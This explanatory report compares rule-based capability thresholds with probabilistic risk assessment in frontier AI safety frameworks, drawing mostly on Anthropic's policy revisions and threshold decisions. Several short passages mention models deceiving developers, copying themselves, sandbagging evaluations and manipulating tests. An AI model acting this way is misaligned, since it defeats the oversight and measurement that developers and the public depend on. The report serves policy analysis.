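# Rule-based and probabilistic risk assessment in frontier AI safety frameworks

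## Safety frameworks and the two ways of judging risk

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will decide whether a new model is safe enough to train, use inside the company or release. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. The frameworks cover severe harm, while everyday faults such as mistaken or offensive answers fall under other policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the earliest framework, described this harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that could not have happened without it.

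Most frameworks follow a similar plan, which the nonprofit evaluator METR catalogued in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for them, and strengthens its safeguards when a model comes close to having them. A safeguard is anything that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR compared set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger required safeguards or a decision. Nine also give conditions under which the company would hold back a release.

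The frameworks most often cover three dangers: help with biological weapons (usually alongside chemical ones), cyberattacks, and automated AI research, in which models do the work of expert researchers and so speed up AI development. Some frameworks add loss of control, where a model deceives its developers, copies itself to other servers or pursues its own goals. The frameworks differ in what they cover. Cohere's, for instance, is mostly about malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

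### How the frameworks arose

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, came up with the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI safety levels" on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the security and deployment measures required at that level. The company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities called for measures it did not yet have in place. It defined only the level it had reached and the next one, and admitted that this meant "building the airplane while flying it". It has revised the policy many times since, most heavily in February 2026.

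At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework and explain how it had chosen its risk thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. At the same summit, 27 countries made a looser promise to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

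METR counted twelve companies with a published framework in December 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still found twelve in September 2026. Among the other signatories, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including Mistral and Zhipu, while IBM and Samsung had published a different kind of document.

Safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice but now have some legal force. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026). Neither regime settles how companies should assess risk. The European code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without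 defining them, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

### What risk means

In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick defined risk by three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adopts this definition for AI. Risk is a set of triplets ⟨s, p, x⟩, each made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. A scenario is a causal chain from a source of danger to a concrete harm. For example, a person with little training might ask a model for help with a known pathogen, get past its refusals, make the pathogen and release it.

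Keeping the whole set matters because multiplying likelihood by severity loses information. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but few people would treat them alike.

International standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give priority to Guide 51 because human lives are at stake. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five leading frameworks with the standards and found that developers often left their definition of risk implicit,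 along with the reasons for their thresholds and how they inferred likelihood and severity from test results.

### Rules and estimates

In a rule-based assessment, which engineers call deterministic, the assessor checks whether stated conditions hold and gives a pass or fail. For example, before an aircraft can enter service, its manufacturer must show that it can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, regardless of how rarely engines fail.

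In a probabilistic assessment, the assessor estimates how likely each path to harm is and how much harm it would do. Nuclear engineers do this when they estimate the yearly chance of damage to a reactor core. The result is a risk profile, which gives the probabilities of harms of different sizes. Someone must then compare this profile with a limit to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Banks use both rule-based and probabilistic risk assessment. A regulator's stress test checks whether a bank would survive a fixed, hypothetical severe recession. The bank's own analysts also calculate value-at-risk. A one-day value-at-risk of $1 million at 95% means a 95% chance of losing no more than $1 million in a day. This figure doesn't show how large losses could be in the remaining 5% of cases, and for catastrophic harm the worst few per cent of outcomes matter most. Analysts therefore also calculate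 the average loss in those cases.

Assessors who apply rules pick a few severe scenarios and assume the worst about each, to leave a margin for what they don't know, while those who estimate probabilities try to cover every credible scenario realistically. The two methods can give different answers about the same system even when both are applied correctly. A system may pass every test and still carry a large total risk from scenarios that nobody listed, or it may fail a test because of an event so rare that it adds little to the total risk.

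Anthropic's first policy set a rule that a model would count as showing early signs of the ability to replicate itself if it succeeded on 50% of a fixed list of tasks. Applying this rule did not require anyone to estimate how likely a model with that score was to escape, or what it would do next.

### Three things that people confuse

The word "deterministic" causes trouble because writers use it both for a rule and for a guarantee.

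A rule requires the developer to have safeguards Y in place if a model can do X. A company can follow the rule exactly and still release a model that causes a disaster, because its tests missed an ability or Y was too weak.

A guarantee is a claim that a system will not do Z under given conditions. Engineers can come close to this with an aircraft because they understand the physics of flight, but developers cannot do the same with a current frontier model. Touzet and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has too many possible behaviours for anyone to list the credible accidents in advance, that models sometimes find ways around the limits set for them, and that nobody can directly test for some catastrophes, such as loss of control.

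An estimate of harm is a prediction, such as how many additional deaths to expect in a year if a company releases a model, and it does not by itself require anyone to act.

Rule-based and probabilistic assessment can be combined. For example, the rule "Do not release a model that raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack above a stated figure" requires a probability estimate. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold. It covers a model that gives attackers with low to medium resources enough uplift (a better chance of carrying out a harmful act) to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is a probabilistic quantity, so anyone applying the threshold has to estimate it, however roughly.

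A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can be a record that rules were followed, a proof about the system's behaviour, an estimate of harm or some combination, so a safety case can draw on either way of judging risk. Touzet and colleagues warn against substituting a safety case for risk modelling, because its writers look for the minimum evidence needed to show safety credibly and need not look for every way the system could fail.

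### The stages of an assessment

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues divide risk management into five stages, adapted from ISO 31000: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Each stage involves a choice between a rule and an estimate, as the biological example shows.

In the planning stage, a company sets the scope, the objectives and the criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria may include a capability threshold, such as "can help a novice make a known biological agent", or a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm. This choice probably matters most, because if the criteria mention only capabilities, no later step requires anyone to estimate harm.

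Risk identification is the search for sources of danger and the events that could follow from them. A rule-based assessment needs only a short list of severe scenarios, but a probabilistic one needs a much wider search, because any scenario that nobody thought of is counted as zero in the total risk.

In the analysis stage, a rule-based assessor only has to test whether the model has crossed a threshold, while a probabilistic assessor uses the test result to estimate risk. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, so the assessor must still work out who would attempt an attack, how often, with what resources, and how much the model's help would change their chance of success.

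Risk evaluation compares the result with the criteria and leads to a decision. Under a rule, the result determines the decision, at least in principle. With a probabilistic estimate, the company must also decide how to treat uncertainty, for instance whether the central estimate or the pessimistic one has to fall below the limit.

Mitigation means reducing risk to an acceptable level. A rule specifies the safeguards in advance. Under a risk threshold, the developer can choose among safeguards but has to estimate how much each one reduces risk.

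Assessors then evaluate again with the safeguards in place. *Inherent risk* is the risk before accounting for safeguards, and *residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for them. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline.

The choice of baseline can determine how dangerous a model appears. In 2023 Anthropic measured misuse against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from this baseline, reasoning that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. OpenAI compares the help a novice could get from its models with the help available from 2021 tools. The same model would have looked far less dangerous if either company had used its rivals' current models as the baseline. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues therefore advise developers that use marginal risk to define it and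 state their baseline.

### What the two sides want

Most people in this dispute accept some rules and some estimates, and disagree over which should decide.

Advocates of rules want commitments that outsiders can check and that nobody can loosen by producing a convenient number. Part of their case is moral. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea of "red lines" for AI to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some dangers outright instead of managing them. Another part is that nobody can verify probabilistic assessments, which is why the US Navy's submarine safety programme does not use them for certification. The numbers may also mean little, because classical probabilistic methods assume that engineers can specify most failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this a poor fit for language models in open-ended use, and *Clear, Compelling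 Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, expresses a similar doubt about many quantitative methods.

Advocates of estimates answer that a capability threshold leaves out harm, which is what people care about. Without figures, a company cannot easily compare a biological danger with a cyber one, find the step in a scenario where a safeguard would help most, or weigh a risk against a benefit. Touzet and colleagues make this case, but concede that figures are not necessarily more accurate than words and that people trust precise-looking numbers too much. Their better argument is that later evidence can correct a figure published with its uncertainty, whereas "significant risk" is hard to prove wrong. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer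 2026* (2026) made the same criticism of some of the newer versions.

Those who favor combining the two methods would use each for different risks. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries and found both methods in every one. For AI, they propose deterministic proof against harms so severe that their probability "must be zero", and probability estimates for the wider range of risks. Aviation does not achieve literal zero, since the climb test covers one failure under stated conditions. The European code allows a less strict combination, in which companies define risk tiers by capability and may add risk estimates.

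The larger difficulty is that the proofs do not exist yet, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems that developers could verify to be safe. They also suspect that developers will need hard guarantees at about the time when estimates become less reliable, because models will be too capable for the available tests or will be deliberately underperforming on them.

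## Writing fixed rules: capability thresholds and required safeguards

An if-then rule ties a test result to an action the developer chose in advance. To write one, the developer names a danger, defines the model capability that would create it, and chooses tests for that capability. The developer then sets the trigger below the dangerous level to leave a margin, and specifies the safeguards required when a model reaches the trigger.

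### A biological weapons rule from start to finish

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains two rules on chemical and biological weapons. The simpler one covers the risk that an individual or small group causes catastrophic damage with a weapon that people already know how to make. A model would create this risk if it had the ability "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

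Developers test only parts of a model's ability to help novices build a biological weapon, because testing it directly would mean letting volunteers build one. They give models biology exams, ask specialists to grade the plans a model produces, and run laboratory trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work with and without a model's help.

The margin guards against a model becoming dangerous between two tests. Anthropic's first policy measured it in effective compute, which is the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company tested again after every fourfold increase and wanted a sixfold gap between the trigger and the danger point. A model just below the trigger at compute C would therefore face its next test by 4C, before the danger point near 6C. This worked only if ability grew smoothly with compute. Anthropic dropped the sixfold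 figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise margin. It now relies on informal estimates of how much a model would improve with further work.

Anthropic calls the safeguards for this rule its ASL-3 protections, after the third of its AI Safety Levels. They include classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and access controls for trusted users exempt from that screening. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks (prompts that bypass the safeguards) and protects the weights against theft. It first activated these protections in May 2025.

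Once the rule is written, applying it is quick. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model. In the *System Card* (2026) released with them, Anthropic judged that the model had reached the known-weapons threshold. It released Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic's other rule covers new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. It applies when a model lets a well-funded team do work that, with only the best AI models of 2023, would require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic plans to respond by extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses and advising policymakers on how to detect the most likely threats early. Anthropic judged in the system card, "with some uncertainty", that the 5.1 model fell short of this threshold.

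OpenAI and Google DeepMind word their rules against the same danger differently. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or if it can carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical one. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold, described earlier, if it gives attackers enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale.

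Anthropic and OpenAI define their thresholds by what a person could do with the model, whereas Google DeepMind defines its thresholds by how much harm would follow. OpenAI states its baseline, but Anthropic's rule on known weapons doesn't state one. A model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's, even if everyone agreed on the test results.

### What speaks for rules

A rule is quick to apply because its writers did the difficult analysis beforehand. Writing it early also reduces conflicts of interest. When Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, nobody knew which product they would delay, so nobody had a reason to weaken them to protect a particular launch.

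Some evidence suggests that this pressure works. In the post announcing its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the old rules pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, because it could not otherwise meet its own ASL-3 standard. The company is judging its own policy, but it did activate the safeguards, at what it calls reasonable cost. It also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built similar biological classifiers.

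Making a rule public also gives a developer a reason to keep it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI argue that releasing a model in breach of a promise to pause would attract scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a published report that concludes the risk is unacceptably high and then justifies release anyway. This is probably the best argument for rules, since it holds even where a rule is a crude measure of danger.

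The weakness of fixed rules is that a developer can change the ones it sets for itself. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, five of them in 2026.

### Vague triggers

Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. In some cases, a model had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether the model had crossed it. Words such as "significantly" and "serious potential" allow this ambiguity, and better wording would help only if tests could show whether a model had crossed the threshold.

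Testing a model against the new-weapons threshold can produce mixed evidence. In November 2026, Anthropic had teams use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

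Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". This description is harsh but hard to rebut. The time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and without a figure fixed beforehand, the company decides which result counts after seeing both. That removes much of the advantage of writing the rule in advance.

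When Anthropic has been unsure whether a model crossed a capability threshold, it has applied the required safeguards as if the model had. This is sensible for a single release. However, Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and rival developers to act, and it did not foresee that precautions taken under uncertainty would persuade few people.

### Tests that saturate

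A test saturates when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. If a model fails an easy test, the developer has good evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer use the test to declare it safe, but also can't conclude that it is dangerous, because passing shows only that the test was too easy.

Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that its staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

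Tests of automated AI research became less useful in the same way. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to judge that its models had not reached the threshold. The sample was small, and the respondents worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer. The report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this source was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. By August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated, and it held its rating of "low" with noticeably less confidence.

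Harder tests help for a while, but they take time to build. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

### Proxies and how to game them

A proxy is something easy to measure, such as a score on a list of tasks, that stands in for the ability a rule is about. A developer can lower the score without obviously cheating by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Anthropic's first policy tried to prevent this by setting aside 1% of compute for drawing out the model's abilities. Since October 2024 the company has instead aimed to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries, which is closer to the real danger but harder for an outsider to check. The model itself is another possible source of error. In its current policy, Anthropic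 declines to guarantee that it can always rule out sabotage by its models, partly because they may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a cruder proxy for capability, the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers know how much computation a model will use before training ends, and the figure needs no interpretation.

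But a fixed compute limit becomes a less reliable measure of a model's abilities each year as algorithms improve. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a rate Anthropic uses as an illustration in its policy. A model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later, and would fall below California's limit with the same abilities. A compute limit also takes no account of the training data. EU law partly addresses these problems by letting a company argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the limit, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below the limit as posing such a risk. The limit then determines who must carry out an assessment but not what the assessment will find, which is about as much as compute can support.

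OpenAI has proposed a different proxy. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with each company showing that it has adequate safeguards before passing a limit. The limits would change over time. As The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

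perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models score lower, so a limit on ability would be a floor on perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because it does not saturate as exam scores do, and it falls fairly steadily as models grow. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks.

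This last objection seems the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or running experiments without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models in ways the rule did not measure. A rule that changes what companies build and makes its own measurements less informative could leave everyone worse off, which is a bigger problem than inaccuracy alone.

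### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Under a strict rule, the company that judges the test results must also add expensive safeguards or delay the release if it finds that a model has reached a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one justification for rewriting its policy. The higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached them, which could have misled the public about the risk.

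When the evidence is ambiguous, a tired team with a launch date can read it favourably and honestly conclude that its model has not crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Stricter rules make the problem worse, because a company gains more by deciding that they do not apply yet.

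### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic organised its policy around AI Safety Levels and left the fourth and higher levels largely undefined. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary.

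The first policy included an exception to this promise, allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. In a footnote, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

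Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment not to train or deploy. Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

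The company also gave practical reasons: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research institute RAND had described SL5, its highest security standard for model weights, as "currently not possible". SL5 aims to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined its fourth and fifth levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

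The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two are close on known biological weapons, and Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections without conditions. They diverge at higher thresholds. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers have security at roughly RAND's SL4, one step below the highest standard, but in its own plan it promises only "moonshot" research projects on security. The recommendations also replace the list of controls for each level with a call for a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong argument.

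The change comes with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that Anthropic describes as ambitious but not binding, and with risk reports due every three to six months. The reports cover the company's models as a group, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve the report.

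Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will also delay if its own safeguards fall short of those of its relevant rivals and it has strong evidence that all of them can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if others did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if others do or if it has a clear lead.

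Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in exchange. They prefer the third option, and they value the risk reports, particularly for covering internal models. They also stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

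They still list serious concerns. Dropping the commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy a model with unacceptable risk, and other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is required only under narrow conditions. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability level. They add that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

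Other critics object that Anthropic let people believe its old commitment to pause was firmer than the footnote allowed and did not correct them, so they have less reason to trust the new commitments. Williams and Freund understand this reaction but are less troubled, partly because they never thought a pause likely. Their view of how Anthropic would have behaved is reasonable, but it does not resolve the critics' objection. A rule written in advance is valuable because it binds a company when compliance becomes burdensome, and Anthropic removed this one before that had happened.

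Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause even when none of its promises about competitors required it to, and it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews. In May it redefined the threshold for new weapons. Version 3.4, from July, requires Anthropic to disclose, at least in general terms, when it removes material from a public risk report. It also guarantees access to complete reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. These revisions kept the February structure and did not add a general commitment to pause.

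### The automated research threshold

The same July version reworded the threshold for automated AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic had two such thresholds, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company and one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.0 merged them into a single test of whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Anthropic revised this test in April and again in July, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

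There are now two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a doubling in the rate of progress, which Anthropic must "observe or expect". The doubling is relative to both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

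Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain, because progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9²). This is different from doubling how much each researcher gets done, which might speed up progress by much less.

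By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was close to this line. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the unredacted version and calculated that the report's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. On the ninefold baseline, this would be a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at the threshold. METR's wider study of Anthropic, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

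The other conditions left even more room for disagreement. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read her colleagues' study alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which had evaluated the model in September, also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The next day Anthropic amended its share prospectus to disclose that it had determined the company *had* met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner points out that the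 two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the whole company.

A trigger that allows for expected progress depends on a probabilistic judgement, even though it is part of a rule. Allowing for expected progress can help a company respond to an acceleration in time. Benchmark results show that research has sped up only after the research that produced them is over, and Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had recognised an acceleration late in the past. However, outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

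The case also shows that a model can cross a threshold while the risk it poses is low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Both can be true because the threshold measures the speed of progress. Fast progress is a sign that dangerous abilities may arrive before the safeguards do, but how much harm today's models might cause depends on what they can do and how well those safeguards work.

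A risk rating can also change without a model crossing a capability threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not because of a capability threshold. Reading a crossed threshold as "dangerous" or an uncrossed one as "safe" will sometimes be wrong.

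Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met. Under its own plan, the company will carry out its security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment and safeguards more thoroughly. It will also have outsiders review its reports on this work. The stronger measures, such as protection against insiders, including the chief executive, are recommendations for the industry.

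One part of the policy is also hard to apply to the November determination. The conditional promises to delay, and the requirement for outside review of heavily redacted reports, apply to a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses this threshold. But the determination concerned the company's overall progress, and the only new model it assessed that week did not cross the threshold. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

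## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

A capability threshold marks what a model can do, but it does not specify how much harm the developer is prepared to risk. A probability estimate does not specify this either. If an assessor estimates that releasing a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, someone must set the largest acceptable chance of such an attack before anyone can judge whether the risk is too high. This limit is called a risk threshold, or risk tolerance.

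A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, even if it never wrote down a figure. As with a capability rule, it should write the figure down before a planned launch can influence the choice.

### Limits in other industries

The simplest limit caps the chance that any one person dies. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed several industries and found that many regulators set this limit at one in a million per year. The limit suits a power station or a chemical plant, where the people at risk mostly live nearby, but an AI model could contribute to harm anywhere. If each of eight billion people faced a yearly risk of one in a million, 8,000 deaths would be expected each year. A model with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everybody would also just meet the limit.

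Regulators often add a societal limit, which caps the frequency of events that kill many people at once. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. Analysts draw this limit as a downward-sloping line on an F/N diagram, which plots yearly frequency (F) against the number of deaths (N).

The table gives some limits that Koessler and colleagues collected, along with American nuclear limits from Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

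| Activity | Event | Limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents a safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Koessler and colleagues |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Behrens and Özcan |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
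| UK transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 per year; acceptable at 1 in a million | Koessler and colleagues |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion per year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion | Koessler and colleagues |

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. They cover different activities, so some gap is expected, but it's hard to believe that the activities explain all of it. An AI company that wanted to borrow a limit from another industry could find one to support almost any conclusion.

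Many industries combine two limits on risk with a duty to keep reducing it, an approach that began with Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. An activity is prohibited if its risk is above the upper limit, and the operator need do no more if the risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. According to Behrens and Özcan, Britain's nuclear regulator relies more on this principle than on fixed numbers and judges each plant separately.

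ALARP is attractive because it does not let an operator stop reducing risk as soon as the risk falls below the upper limit. Critics call it vague and say it stifles innovation and makes people too cautious. With AI, the vagueness might instead make companies less cautious, since a company in a close race can describe almost any delay as grossly expensive.

A regulator can also derive a limit by weighing costs against benefits, though few have done so systematically. Maritime regulators did, by estimating aviation's benefit per death, with company revenue as the measure of benefit, and applying the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue would miss benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify.

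Most regulators have copied limits from other industries or countries. Some have looked at risks people already accept, such as the risk of driving, and the US nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal. It is not obvious what a general-purpose AI model should be compared with.

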